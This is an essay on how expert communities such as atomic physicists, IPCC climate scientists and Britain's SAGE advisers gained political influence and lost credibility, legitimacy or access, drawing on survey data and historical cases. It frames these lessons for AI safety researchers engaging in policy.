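# What expert communities lose when they seek political influence, and what this means for AI safety researchers

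## What expert legitimacy is and how it is measured

Expert legitimacy is an audience's acceptance that people with specialised knowledge may properly influence a public decision. Governments rely on experts because ministers and legislators cannot work out for themselves how a virus spreads or how far carbon dioxide will warm the planet. Much of an expert's influence comes from seeming to want only the right answer, so advocating a policy can weaken it. If a climatologist who has reported temperatures for twenty years calls for a carbon tax, her listeners have a reason to wonder whether her support for the tax shaped her findings, even if she goes on reporting temperatures exactly as before.

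AI safety researchers now face this difficulty. They work in companies, universities, non-profits and government bodies, studying how advanced AI could cause severe harm and how to prevent it. They became much more involved in politics between 2023 and late 2026. The worst harms they warn about have not happened, so legislators have to judge the warnings mostly by who gives them.

### Credibility, legitimacy and access

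Credibility is how much an audience believes an expert's factual claims. Legitimacy is how much it accepts experts' influence on a decision as proper. A parent can believe all of an epidemiologist's figures on classroom infection and still think that elected officials should decide whether schools open. Access is an expert's standing with those officials, such as a committee seat or a security clearance, and an adviser can lose it while the public still trusts her. A legitimacy cost is any loss of credibility, legitimacy or access that results from seeking political influence.

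Some writers apply "credible" and "legitimate" to information instead of people. *From regional climate models to usable information* summarises a scheme by Cash and colleagues in which information is credible if it meets scientific standards of technical adequacy, and legitimate if the process behind it was fair and took account of the values of the people it affects. The two uses are similar in that both allow for people refusing to be governed by a technically sound finding.

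Advocacy here means publicly recommending a policy through ordinary channels, such as articles, interviews and testimony to a legislature. Activism means direct public action, such as marches, campaigns and civil disobedience.

Three audiences can penalize an expert for either. The public can stop believing her, and officials can stop inviting her. Fellow scientists, who also referee her papers, can withdraw the professional regard that made her an expert.

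### What climate scientists fear

Messling, Lu and van Eck (2025), in *Advocacy*, interviewed 47 climate specialists, 27 in the United States and 20 in Britain, between April and August 2018. Forty-one were natural scientists doing climate research and six mainly helped communicate it. The researchers grouped the responses into four concerns. Two count against advocacy: political values may bias the science, or seem to, and scientists may abuse their authority by speaking on matters outside their field. The other two count in its favour, since scientists may have a duty to defend their findings against misuse and a duty to warn people of harm. One person could hold several of these concerns.

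Interviewees feared the public's suspicion, and some described being accused of inventing the climate problem to further their careers. But Messling and colleagues call losing the trust of other scientists "the primary concern", because peers validate a scientist's work. One interviewee recalled a senior figure publicly accusing a group of colleagues, without naming them, of chasing fame. Many of the younger scientists wanted to advocate more but worried about their careers, and some planned to wait until they had built a reputation.

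The interviews also describe how a scientist can become an advocate without deciding to. She presents her results to policymakers and takes care to recommend nothing. When policy does not change, she concludes that they have not understood and goes back to explain again. But they may have understood and weighed the matter differently, in which case she is now pressing for a policy while thinking of it as education. Keeping quiet can also be seen as taking a side. One interviewee reported accusations of siding with the opponents of climate action by saying nothing.

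All of this evidence is about scientists' fears. Messling and colleagues recruited partly through referrals from other interviewees, so their study cannot show how common each worry is among climate scientists. They also did not question the public or officials, so the study cannot show whether audiences actually punish advocacy.

### Epistemic communities

Political scientists have had more to say about how experts acquire influence. The usual starting point is the work of Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*. Haas wrote about epistemic communities: networks of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy there. Members have four things in common:

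- values that give them a reason to act;
- beliefs about what causes the problem, and so about which policies would produce which results;
- standards for judging what counts as valid knowledge;
- a policy enterprise, meaning a set of practices aimed at a problem whose solution they think would improve human welfare.

Experts can gain influence when a shock or crisis leaves leaders uncertain. Leaders may not know which course of action serves even their own interests, so they turn to people who can explain cause and effect. The experts then rule out some options and help draft others, and if they take up posts in ministries and international secretariats, their outlook can outlast the crisis. Haas notes that some leaders instead want backing for a policy they have already chosen, or someone to share the blame if it fails.

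His special issue included studies of the ozone layer, whaling and nuclear arms control. In the arms control study, *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) argued that because no nuclear war had taken place, leaders based their expectations of one on theories and abstract models supplied by an American epistemic community.

By Haas's definition, an epistemic community therefore has values and a policy aim, but its members' training and reputation for expertise still give them access to policymakers. Haas says they differ from an interest group because they would withdraw from the policy debate if contrary evidence undermined their beliefs about causes. In the whaling case, the whale scientists were an epistemic community, while the industry managers and environmental lobbyists were interest groups.

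This test is hard for outsiders to apply because it concerns what experts would do if certain evidence turned up, and usually it hasn't. Outsiders have to take the answer on trust, so their judgment again depends on how credible they find the experts.

Haas also acknowledged that when the evidence is ambiguous and experts split into factions, issues have tended to be settled more on their political merits than their technical ones. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that the concept had evolved little since 1992 and that most research still focused on groups of scientists and single case studies. Single cases are a poor basis for comparing communities that kept their influence with those that lost it.

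### Pielke's four roles

While Haas described groups, Roger Pielke Jr., another political scientist, wrote about the choice each expert faces. His book *The Honest Broker* supplies much of the vocabulary scientists now use for that choice. He distinguishes four roles and illustrates them with an out-of-town visitor who asks where to eat, an example Sheila Jasanoff retold in her review of the book in American Scientist (2008).

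The *pure scientist* tells the visitor only what makes a healthy diet. In *SERIES*, an online introduction to the framework, Pielke doubts that anyone occupies this role for long, because funders expect research to be relevant.

The *science arbiter* answers whatever factual questions decision-makers ask. Expert advisory committees do this for governments; the Swiss portal naturalsciences.ch gives Switzerland's Covid-19 taskforce as an example.

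The *issue advocate* promotes one option, like a local who steers a visitor towards a favourite restaurant. *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?* (Dotson, 2022) cites the climate scientist James Hansen, who told the public that solving the climate crisis requires nuclear energy.

The *honest broker of policy alternatives* gives the visitor information on all the restaurants and lets the visitor choose. Pielke compares this to a travel website such as Expedia. He thinks a committee can fill this role better than any individual, because one person rarely knows everything relevant and everyone has biases.

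In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, a book chapter, Pielke (2007) accepts open advocacy and grants issue advocates "a noble role" in any democracy. He objects to a fifth figure, the *stealth issue advocate*, who promotes a policy while posing as a pure scientist or an arbiter. *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that he has made this charge against the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments.

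Pielke explains the complaint with two imagined meetings. In the first, fifty people hear that a tornado is coming and must decide whether to go down to the basement. They all want to survive, so information about the tornado's path largely settles the matter. In the second, the same fifty people must decide whether to permit abortion in their community, and no amount of new data will bring them to agree. Pielke argues that scientists do damage when they treat a dispute like the second as if it were like the first. Each side then hides its values inside an argument about data, and everyone with different values trusts the data less.

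Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology studies, thought the scheme too simple. Her main objection is that collecting and organising information already involves value judgements, so no list of restaurants can be neutral. Dotson makes a similar point, citing the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who held that no expert has the time, information or value-free standpoint to identify the correct policy. One of the climate scientists whom Messling and colleagues interviewed likewise said that a colleague who claimed to give only facts had chosen which ones to give from the billions available.

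Jasanoff added that offering more options does not always help. Her example is Britain's Warnock report of 1984, which recommended a fourteen-day limit for research on human embryos. The report narrowed the options and, by her account, gave both science and the public a limit they could accept. She also argued that disputes move between Pielke's two meetings as knowledge grows, so an expert cannot always tell in advance which one she is in.

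The objection seriously weakens the idea of a neutral broker, since someone who sets out six climate policies has chosen which six to include. It weakens the distinction between open and stealth advocacy much less, because listeners can still tell an expert who says "I favour this, and here is why" from one who claims that the evidence leaves no choice. Jasanoff's own advice was for experts to act as brokers of *scientific* alternatives, disclosing how uncertain they are and where their information runs out.

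### The Pew series and its limits

The most widely used American measure comes from the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation that has asked since 2016 how much confidence people have in scientists "to act in the best interests of the public". *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* (Kennedy and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that 77% of adults had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in October 2025, down from 87% in April 2020. The 2025 figure was 90% among Democrats and people who lean Democratic, and 65% among Republicans and people who lean Republican. Nearly all of the Republican loss, 22 points, came between April 2020 and December 2021.

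Pew's question, as worded, is about scientists' motives, which are related to credibility but distinct from it, and it does not measure legitimacy. *Public Trust in Scientists and Views on Their Role in Policymaking* (Tyson and Kennedy, 2024) reports a second question that does, put to about half of a sample of 9,593 adults in October 2024. Of those asked, 51% wanted scientists to take an active role in policy debates about scientific issues, and 48% wanted them to establish the facts and stay out of those debates. In the same survey, 76% expressed confidence in scientists, so many Americans trust scientists but would rather they stayed out of policy debates.

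The two measures also moved differently. Support for an active role was 60% in both 2019 and spring 2020, then dropped to 48% by September 2022. It fell 14 points among Republicans and 9 among Democrats, but the share of Democrats with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists hardly changed.

The series by itself cannot show that scientists' conduct in the pandemic caused the fall in confidence after 2020, partly because the fall is measured from a peak in April 2020. The full results from Pew Research Center (2026) put confidence at 76% in 2016, and it was close to that level in 2025. Another American survey found similar stability over a longer period. According to the magazine feature *The surprising truth about trust in science*, the share with at least some confidence in the scientific community stayed above 80% from 1973 to 2024, although the share with a great deal dropped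 sharply in 2022.

Scientists also had company. Pew asks the same question about other groups, and all of them lost ground over the same twenty months.

| Group | April 2020 | December 2021 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists | 87% | 77% | 77% |
| The military | 83% | 74% | 76% |
| School principals | 83% | 65% | 70% |
| Police officers | 78% | 69% | 70% |
| Religious leaders | 63% | 55% | 56% |
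| Journalists | 48% | 40% | 47% |
| Business leaders | 48% | 40% | 36% |
| Elected officials | 36% | 24% | 28% |

*Share of US adults with a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in each group. Most figures add two rounded percentages and may be a point out.*

Confidence in scientists had fallen ten points by December 2021. It fell nine points for the military and the police, eight for religious and business leaders, and eighteen for school principals. Campaigning for lockdowns presumably does not explain the military's decline. If something was lowering confidence in American institutions generally, it could account for most of the scientists' decline too. Scientists' own conduct may still have contributed, since a national average can hide a large loss among Republicans that has its own causes, and each group in the table had its own troubles in those months.

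Pew also does not record what respondents had seen scientists do. Someone who lost confidence in 2021 may have been reacting to a scientist who campaigned for a policy, a politician who attacked a scientist, or advice that changed, and their survey answer would be the same in each case. Separating these causes requires an experiment in which some people read a scientist's findings with a policy demand and comparable people read only the findings.

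## How physicists, climate scientists and epidemiologists gained influence

Physicists, climate scientists and epidemiologists all gained political influence because they had knowledge governments needed, but they took different routes. American atomic scientists ran a public campaign over a bill in Congress in 1945 and 1946. Climate scientists have worked since 1988 through the IPCC, an assessment body whose members are governments. British epidemiologists advised ministers from inside government in the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic. These routes mattered later because they determined whom the experts depended on and what people could blame them for.

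### The atomic scientists' campaign

The physicists began with private persuasion. In the summer of 1944, Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who had explained nuclear fission, met both Churchill and Roosevelt and urged them to approach Stalin about controlling the bomb before an arms race began. *Not just Oppenheimer* (von Hippel, 2024) recounts that Churchill vetoed the idea and talked of confining Bohr.

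In June 1945 a committee at the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory, which had designed the reactors for making plutonium, tried again in writing. Its chairman was James Franck, a refugee from Germany, and its members included Leo Szilard, who had conceived the nuclear chain reaction. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that secrecy would protect the United States for a few years at most, because scientists everywhere knew the basic physics. It added that the country could not monopolize the world's uranium, and that a larger stockpile would not make it safe, because a rival who feared that stockpile might strike first. The report concluded that only an international agreement could prevent an arms race, and that bombing Japan without warning would destroy the trust such an agreement needed. It proposed demonstrating the weapon to representatives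 of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. It also outlined possible controls, such as rationing uranium ore and accounting for every pound mined.

Franck and his colleagues wrote that they did "not presume to speak authoritatively on problems of national and international policy". They still made recommendations because, they said, they belonged to a small group that knew of a danger the rest of mankind did not. In Pielke's terms they were open issue advocates, although their report was secret. They thought other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, which was a good forecast, since the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

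The report did not change the decision. The Interim Committee, which advised on the use of the bomb under Secretary of War Henry Stimson, consulted four senior scientists: Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Arthur Compton and Ernest Lawrence. They answered that they could propose "no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war". Von Hippel objects that the committee had asked whether a demonstration could make Japan surrender as effectively as bombing cities, which left out the Chicago group's main concern, how the Soviet Union would react. The four advisers may well have been right about Japan. They also went beyond the committee's question and held that the United States should inform its allies, who then included the Soviet Union, before it used the weapon, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's history of the bomb project.

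After Hiroshima, the scientists had a public audience. About sixty people came to a first large meeting at Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the bombs, on 20 August 1945, and about five hundred came to another ten days later. *Who was Willy Higinbotham?* (Schletter, 2015) collects the memories of Schletter's father, Willy Higinbotham, the physicist who became the Los Alamos group's first chairman. He recalled the message that there was no secret, there was no defence, and there must be world control. Edward Teller, later the best-known champion of the hydrogen bomb, would not endorse world control because he considered it a political conclusion, not a technical one. By Higinbotham's account, Szilard replied that you don't shout "fire" in a crowded theatre without telling people where the exits are.

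Teller's reasoning was stronger. Physicists could use their expertise to show that other countries would build bombs and that some bombers would always get through, but not that the Soviet Union would keep a bargain or that Americans ought to give up some sovereignty to get one. But Szilard had a point about usefulness, because a warning without a remedy gives legislators nothing to act on. The scientists kept all three parts, so their audiences heard the same people present a political demand and two technical findings with equal confidence.

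The War Department then gave the scientists a specific bill to oppose. The May-Johnson bill, which reached Congress on 3 October 1945, would have created a powerful commission to run atomic research and allowed military officers to hold its top posts. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, scientists particularly disliked its penalties of ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine for security violations. The House committee planned a single day of hearings.

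Scientists from Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos went to Washington to stop it. Most were around thirty and few had any political experience. Within weeks they founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which soon became the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). It had a small office and one secretary. The scientists called on members of Congress, talked to reporters and lectured to local clubs. TIME's *The Atomic Age* described the House committee as "flooded with scientists' protests".

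Most physicists who already had access to officials supported the bill. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence signed a letter urging Congress to pass it quickly. They had worked closely with the War Department for years and probably trusted it more than their juniors did. They may also have thought they could improve the bill from within.

The younger scientists offered Congress explanations of a technology that had been secret until August. Few members understood it, yet they had to legislate on it. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes how the League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a trade union federation, sided with the scientists. The House committee added a second day of hearings, at which Szilard testified, and President Truman eventually withdrew his support for the bill. A new Senate committee under Brien McMahon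 of Connecticut spent much of November and December learning about atomic energy, with the physicist Edward Condon as its adviser. McMahon then introduced a substitute bill that gave civilians control.

The scientists made opposition to the May-Johnson bill respectable and supplied its arguments, but they needed politicians who had their own reasons to use those arguments. In *Our History*, the Federation of American Scientists calls itself "instrumental" in passing the new law. An organisation is likely to credit itself, but the historian Alex Wellerstein reaches a similar view in *Liminal 1946* (2013), calling the scientists "a formidable lobby". He adds that McMahon, a first-term senator, saw a chance to make atomic energy his issue. Another senator, Arthur Vandenberg, had held up the May-Johnson bill with a parliamentary manoeuvre.

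### What the campaign won and lost

U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946), which Truman signed on 1 August, set up a full-time commission of five, which took over the atomic programme from the army, and a committee of nine civilians to advise the commission on science. The military kept some influence, because an officer had to head the commission's weapons division and a liaison committee from the War and Navy Departments could take its objections as far as the president.

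The scientists did much worse on secrecy. In February 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, leaked news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. Wellerstein thinks the leak served to wreck the campaign against secrecy, and that Groves was not especially worried by the ring. By April the Senate committee had written a severe secrecy clause into McMahon's bill. The House then added FBI investigations of everyone with access to restricted information. It also raised the maximum penalty for espionage or misuse to death or life imprisonment, although the scientists had objected even to ten years in prison. *Security Classification of Information* describes the resulting Act as continuing the wartime project's "comprehensive, rigid controls".

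International control, the aim they cared about most, failed altogether, although the government took it up. A government report of March 1946, largely Oppenheimer's work, proposed that a United Nations authority control the world's uranium and inspect the plants that used it. Bernard Baruch, the financier whom Truman chose to present the plan, added penalties for violators that no country could veto. He also wanted the United States to give up its bombs only in stages, as the controls took effect. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned first and insisted on keeping its veto, and by early 1947 the plan had failed.

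This shouldn't be counted as a loss of legitimacy. The scientists had persuaded their own government to propose something close to what they wanted, which was a lot of influence for a movement less than a year old. They had no influence over Stalin, who was building a bomb in secret, and Wellerstein doubts that American good faith would have changed Stalin's mind.

The campaign's main weakness was that it depended on public attention, and its leaders knew they had to sustain it. Mian, Prager and von Hippel (2021) recall that Albert Einstein announced an Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists in 1946 to educate the public, believing that "an informed citizenry will act for life and not for death". But people lost interest, and the scientists went back to research and teaching. FAS still had nearly 2,500 members in 1948. In 1950 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, confessed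 to spying for the Soviet Union, and the FBI put scientists who favoured arms control agreements under heavy surveillance. FAS declined and did not revive until 1970. Scientists who stayed on the inside were vulnerable too, and Oppenheimer lost his security clearance in 1954.

### Why governments created the IPCC

Unlike the physicists, climate scientists gained a permanent institution, but governments designed it. Scientists had been holding study groups and workshops on climate since the 1960s. In 1985, scientists meeting in Villach, Austria, concluded that greenhouse gases could bring unprecedented warming within decades and urged governments to start considering a treaty. Pearce and Mahony (2023) describe calls for a fuller international assessment, followed by complex negotiations between the American government and the World Meteorological Organization (WMO). In 1988 the WMO and the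 United Nations Environment Programme created the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

Governments could have set up a panel of independent experts, but they chose an intergovernmental one, the IPCC. According to *Origin and Design*, this gave policymakers direct influence over the panel's work, which put its scientific authority at risk, but it also gave scientists a direct line to governments. Hughes reports that Peter Haas, whose theory of epistemic communities might seem to fit the IPCC perfectly, regarded the panel as an attempt by governments to gain control over the scientists and over climate diplomacy. On this reading, governments wanted to know what the scientists knew, but did not want to hear it first from a conference that had already decided what should be done.

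Governments take part at nearly every stage. According to the InterAcademy Partnership's *Climate change assessments*, they agree the scope of each report, elect the scientists who will lead it and nominate authors. The elected leaders then choose the author teams, mainly from the nominations, and look for a spread of countries as well as expertise. Authors are volunteers who assess what others have published and do no new research for the report. Outside experts comment on a first draft, and experts and governments on a second. Two or three review editors per chapter check that the authors have dealt with the comments properly.

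In the last stage, government delegates meet for several days, with the scientists in the room, to go through the Summary for Policymakers line by line and agree on it by consensus. Governments "accept" the underlying chapters, which according to the IPCC (2024) means that the chapters give a comprehensive, objective and balanced view but have not been discussed line by line. After that, apart from small editorial corrections, the authors may change a chapter only to make it consistent with the summary.

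Under that rule, a text negotiated by diplomats can lead to changes in one written by scientists, which looks bad. In practice, the scientists can also object to any sentence in the summary that their chapters do not support. Governments can more easily leave things out. In Berlin in April 2014, they removed from one summary several charts that grouped countries' emissions by national income. The full report kept the analysis, but far fewer people read full reports. *Politics of approval* describes the line-by-line session as a government's last opportunity to contain or elevate what a report means, and notes that the final draft often arrives only a day, or even an hour, before the session starts.

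### Relevant to policy, but not prescriptive

IPCC reports may be relevant to policy but may not prescribe it, a rule that the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The IPCC* (2008) describes as deliberate. For example, the panel reported in 2018 that holding warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot would require the world to bring its net carbon dioxide emissions to zero around 2050. It could also compare the damage at 1.5°C and 2°C and set out the costs of various ways of cutting emissions, but it could not say that governments should choose 1.5°C or that any particular country should tax carbon.

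This is close to Pielke's honest broker. It also partly answers Jasanoff's complaint that somebody always has to choose which options to list, because governments have a large say in that choice and are accountable for it. But the rule restrains a report's wording more than its effect. Governments had already agreed in Paris in 2015 to pursue efforts to limit warming to 1.5°C. For a government that takes that promise seriously, a sentence about what the promise requires has much the same effect as a recommendation, and a campaigner can quote it as one.

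Through the IPCC, climate scientists gained a text that governments find hard to disown, because their own delegates approved it. *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel* (2025), written to help design a similar body for drug-resistant infections, recommends that those who must act on the findings help produce them, so that they become accountable to those findings. But the panel depends on the consent of almost every government in the world, including those that export oil. Its main assessments also come out only every five to seven years, after a process that the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Creating the IPCC* calls "notoriously long and labor-intensive".

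### SAGE and emergency advice

A ministry facing an epidemic that doubles every few days cannot wait for a process like that. In emergencies the British government convenes the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), and stands it down when the emergency is over. SAGE has no fixed membership. The government's chief scientific adviser normally chairs it and invites the specialists each crisis calls for. For Covid-19 the chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, chaired it with the chief medical officer, Chris Whitty. Its first meeting on Covid-19 was on 22 January 2020, before Britain had a confirmed case. The participants were epidemiologists, virologists and behavioural scientists from universities, as well as government scientists.

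The Cabinet Office and government departments set the questions that SAGE's members studied, and the chairs and their secretariat turned these into an agenda. Specialist subgroups did much of the work, including one on mathematical modelling and another on behaviour. A typical question was how far isolating households, closing schools or keeping people apart would lower the peak in demand for hospital beds. SAGE was not responsible for weighing those beds against lost schooling or wages. Ministers got their economic advice mainly from the Treasury and had to combine it with SAGE's advice themselves.

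The wording of the question mattered here, as it had in 1945. A committee asked about transmission will give advice about transmission, however good its members are. SAGE's scientists could suggest better questions through the chairs, but they still needed ministers to state their goals. Advice for keeping hospitals from overflowing can differ a lot from advice for keeping infections as low as possible, and a modeller cannot work out from the data which of the two the government wants.

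Most of the scientists never briefed a minister. Several university teams modelled the epidemic separately, and the modelling subgroup compared their results and wrote an agreed statement. SAGE discussed it and recorded a common position in its minutes, usually with some indication of how confident the members were. Vallance and Whitty took that position to the prime minister and to COBR, the committee that runs the government's emergency response. This arrangement suited ministers, who could not have judged an argument between modelling teams, but it also meant that a good deal of disagreement never reached them.

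On 16 March 2020 SAGE advised the government to bring in further social distancing as soon as possible. That same evening the prime minister, Boris Johnson, asked people to work from home where they could and to stay away from pubs. He announced a national lockdown a week later.

### How advisers became the public face of decisions

Vallance and Whitty regularly stood on either side of Johnson at televised press conferences, and ministers repeatedly said they were following the science. The phrase helped ministers by implying that the evidence left them little choice, and by shifting some of the responsibility for hard decisions onto advisers who had not made them. Haas noted in 1992 that some leaders look to experts for this kind of cover.

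Secrecy made this worse. The government did not publish a list of SAGE's participants until 4 May, and did not start releasing the minutes until the end of that month. Until then, outsiders could not compare the scientists' advice with ministers' decisions, or judge how independent the discussions were. In April it emerged that Johnson's chief political adviser, Dominic Cummings, had attended some of them.

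Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London estimated in March that about 510,000 people in Great Britain would die if nobody did anything to slow the virus. He had modelled the effects of several policies and had no power to order any of them, but the confusion went so far that newspapers called him "Professor Lockdown". Some of the advice was open to dispute, including over how far value judgements had entered into it, but disputing advice is different from blaming a modeller for a Cabinet decision.

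### Speed, independence and blame

SAGE could influence national policy within hours. The physicists needed about three months to turn Congress and the president against the May-Johnson bill, which was quick for a group that started without an office. The IPCC took two years to produce its first report and has taken longer for each full assessment since. That pace would be useless in an epidemic, but it is tolerable for climate change because the main findings have stayed much the same from one report to the next.

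The campaigners were the most independent. They chose their own question and wrote their own message, which no official could edit, but they had no guarantee that anyone would listen once press coverage faded. IPCC authors have less freedom. Governments help set the outline and must approve the summary, but the authors control the chapters, and governments have promised to read the result. SAGE's scientists controlled their methods and conclusions, but not the question they were asked or, for the first few months, whether the public could see their answer.

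The three groups also differed in the blame they attracted, and independence alone does not explain the differences. The atomic scientists took the blame for their own opinions, and when Cold War politics turned against those opinions, the FBI investigated the scientists. IPCC authors share the blame for a summary's message with the governments that approve it, but they alone are blamed for mistakes found in the chapters. SAGE's members were in the worst position, because they were blamed for decisions that were ministers' to make. An adviser in that position can correct the record only by publicly contradicting the minister, who may then not invite her back.

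## How governments cut off advisers who opposed them

The American government twice cut off physicists who had opposed its plans. In 1954 it took away Robert Oppenheimer's security clearance, and in 1973 President Nixon abolished the committee of scientists that had advised the White House since 1957. Both times the advisers lost access while others, including many fellow scientists and about half the Senate, still took them seriously.

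### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

After the first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, the Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers whether it should start an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, then called the Super. The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Oppenheimer, separated facts from opinions more carefully than the Chicago scientists had in 1945. In its main report, the committee explained how a fission bomb might ignite deuterium and why nobody could be sure a design would work without exploding one. It put the chance of a working weapon within five years at better than even. No member present would endorse a crash programme, and the report said so, but the committee left most of the moral and political argument to two annexes.

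Six members, including Oppenheimer, signed the first annex, which contained the sentence "We believe a super bomb should never be produced." They thought the weapon might become one of genocide, and that the existing stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate if the Soviet Union built a super bomb. In the second annex, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted the president to invite other countries to join a pledge against it, since Americans could probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge. None of the eight opposed nuclear weapons as such, and in the same report they asked for more work on battlefield atomic bombs and for studies of how to produce more fissile material.

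The commissioners disagreed and wrote, in a memorandum printed in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, that they could not finally resolve the question. On 31 January 1950 President Truman ordered the work to go ahead. The United States tested a hydrogen device in November 1952, well within the committee's five-year estimate. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), the physicist Herbert York, who ran a weapons laboratory in the 1950s, judged the committee's advice basically correct. He thought the country could safely have waited for a Soviet test. American restraint probably would not have stopped the Soviet programme, which began in earnest at about the same time, but the committee had not relied on that.

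### The Oppenheimer hearing

Oppenheimer kept his clearance for almost four years after Truman's decision. In November 1953, William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower ordered officials to cut Oppenheimer off from secrets while they investigated. By then, Lewis Strauss, who had pressed for the hydrogen bomb in 1949, was the commission's chairman.

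Most of the commission's charges concerned security. Oppenheimer had communist friends and relatives, and he gave money to causes through the Communist Party until 1942. In the winter of 1942–43 a friend, Haakon Chevalier, told him of a way to pass technical information to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer refused, but he waited months to report the approach and then told army security officers a false story about it. The final charge, which concerned policy, was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb and continued to oppose it after Truman's decision.

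At a closed hearing in April and May 1954, the commission's counsel, Roger Robb, used the policy dispute to attack Oppenheimer's honesty. In the extracts in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, Oppenheimer testified that the committee had not meant its opposition to be unqualified and permanent. Robb read him the sentence about never producing the bomb and asked whether it opposed only a crash programme. "No. It opposed the program," Oppenheimer replied. Robb also challenged his claim that the committee had been nearly unanimous, because Glenn Seaborg, who missed the meeting, had written beforehand that he could not conclude the country should hold back.

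The three-man board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, partly because it considered his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing. On 29 June, a day before his consulting contract expired, the commission upheld that result four to one. The majority cited his associations and defects of character, and said it was not relying on his opinions about the bomb.

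The stated grounds for revoking Oppenheimer's clearance had some substance. He admitted lying to security officers, and Eisenhower had introduced a stricter standard for clearances in 1953. But the government already knew about Chevalier and most of the other associations when the commission cleared Oppenheimer in 1947. The biggest change since then was the powerful enemies he had made over weapons policy. That quarrel probably explains why officials reopened his file, and his old lies gave them evidence to use against him.

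Jennifer Granholm, the energy secretary, vacated the ruling in December 2022 because the commission had broken its own rules. For example, Oppenheimer's lawyers could not see some of the evidence that Robb used. Granholm did not reconsider whether Oppenheimer should have had a clearance.

Most scientists sided with Oppenheimer at the time. Nearly five hundred at Los Alamos signed a protest, and many physicists shunned Edward Teller, who had testified that he would feel safer with the country's vital interests in other hands. Oppenheimer remained director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and in 1963 the Atomic Energy Commission itself gave him its Fermi Award. These are signs of professional regard and don't measure public opinion of him.

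### The President's Science Advisory Committee

Eisenhower set up the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) in November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Its job was to give him technical advice independent of agencies promoting their own projects. One such project was the anti-ballistic missile system (ABM), which would shoot down incoming nuclear warheads. *Advice and Dissent* (Primack and von Hippel, 1974) recounts how scientists persuaded both Eisenhower and Kennedy not to deploy it, arguing that the Soviet Union could get through any such defence with multiple warheads and decoys.

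By January 1967 the generals and much of Congress were pressing President Johnson to build an antiballistic missile system. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, brought every past and present presidential science adviser and director of defense research to meet Johnson. All of them except John Foster, the serving research director, advised against deployment. In September McNamara announced a light system anyway, supposedly to defend against China. He cited the scientists' unanimous opposition to a heavy system against the Soviet Union, but according to Primack and von Hippel he left out that all of them except Foster had opposed the light one too.

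Some of the scientists took their case to Congress only after losing it in private. In March 1969 Hans Bethe, James Killian, George Kistiakowsky and York, all former top advisers, testified against the system. On 14 March President Nixon announced Safeguard, a version rearranged to defend missile silos instead of cities. His defense secretary, Melvin Laird, told senators that independent scientists supported Safeguard, and he promised a list of them. The list had eight names. A Senate subcommittee invited four, and three came, but none tried to rebut the technical objections. That August, Safeguard survived in the Senate by 51 votes to 50.

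The dispute over the supersonic transport, a planned airliner, took a similar course. Richard Garwin, a physicist on PSAC, led a 1969 review for Nixon that opposed the project, and the White House kept his report secret. When Congressman Henry Reuss asked about it, Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, who had signed the 1949 annex with Oppenheimer, answered that it would be "unfortunate" to leave the impression that the report was highly critical. Garwin then testified against the aircraft without disclosing the report's contents. Two citizens sued for the report and took the case to appeal. The White House released it in August 1971, five months after Congress had stopped the programme. Garwin's testimony helped the opponents, but Suisman, in *The Great Boomdoggle*, attributes their victory mainly to a citizens' campaign and the public's dislike of sonic booms.

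Early in 1973 Nixon abolished PSAC and the White House science office, and passed some of their duties to Guyford Stever, the director of the National Science Foundation. Stever thought the public challenges to Nixon's programmes were "certainly" an immediate reason (*In War and Peace*, 2002), but they were probably not the only one. Nixon was also cutting back the White House staff after his re-election. Primack and von Hippel write that the scientists' great influence over strategic weapons ended in 1967, before most of the public dissent. By that account, the advisers spoke out partly because they had already lost much of their influence.

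In surveys that year, Americans still reported high confidence in scientists. Congress wanted more technical advice and had just created its own Office of Technology Assessment. Senator Edward Kennedy told Physics Today that conflicting testimony over the supersonic transport was one reason the office was needed. In 1976 Congress also re-established a science office in the White House.

### Confidence and candour

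Nixon had a reasonable complaint. A president needs people who will tell him that a favourite project won't work, and he will say less to them if they may testify against him. Senators are also likely to assume that a presidential adviser knows things other witnesses don't, which makes the adviser's testimony hard to rebut. Not all the dissenters had left office. Garwin was a member of PSAC in 1969 when he sent senators a letter opposing Safeguard. Two of his critics cite that letter in *Reactions to the Guidelines for the Practice of Operations Research* (1972), a collection of letters to a professional journal.

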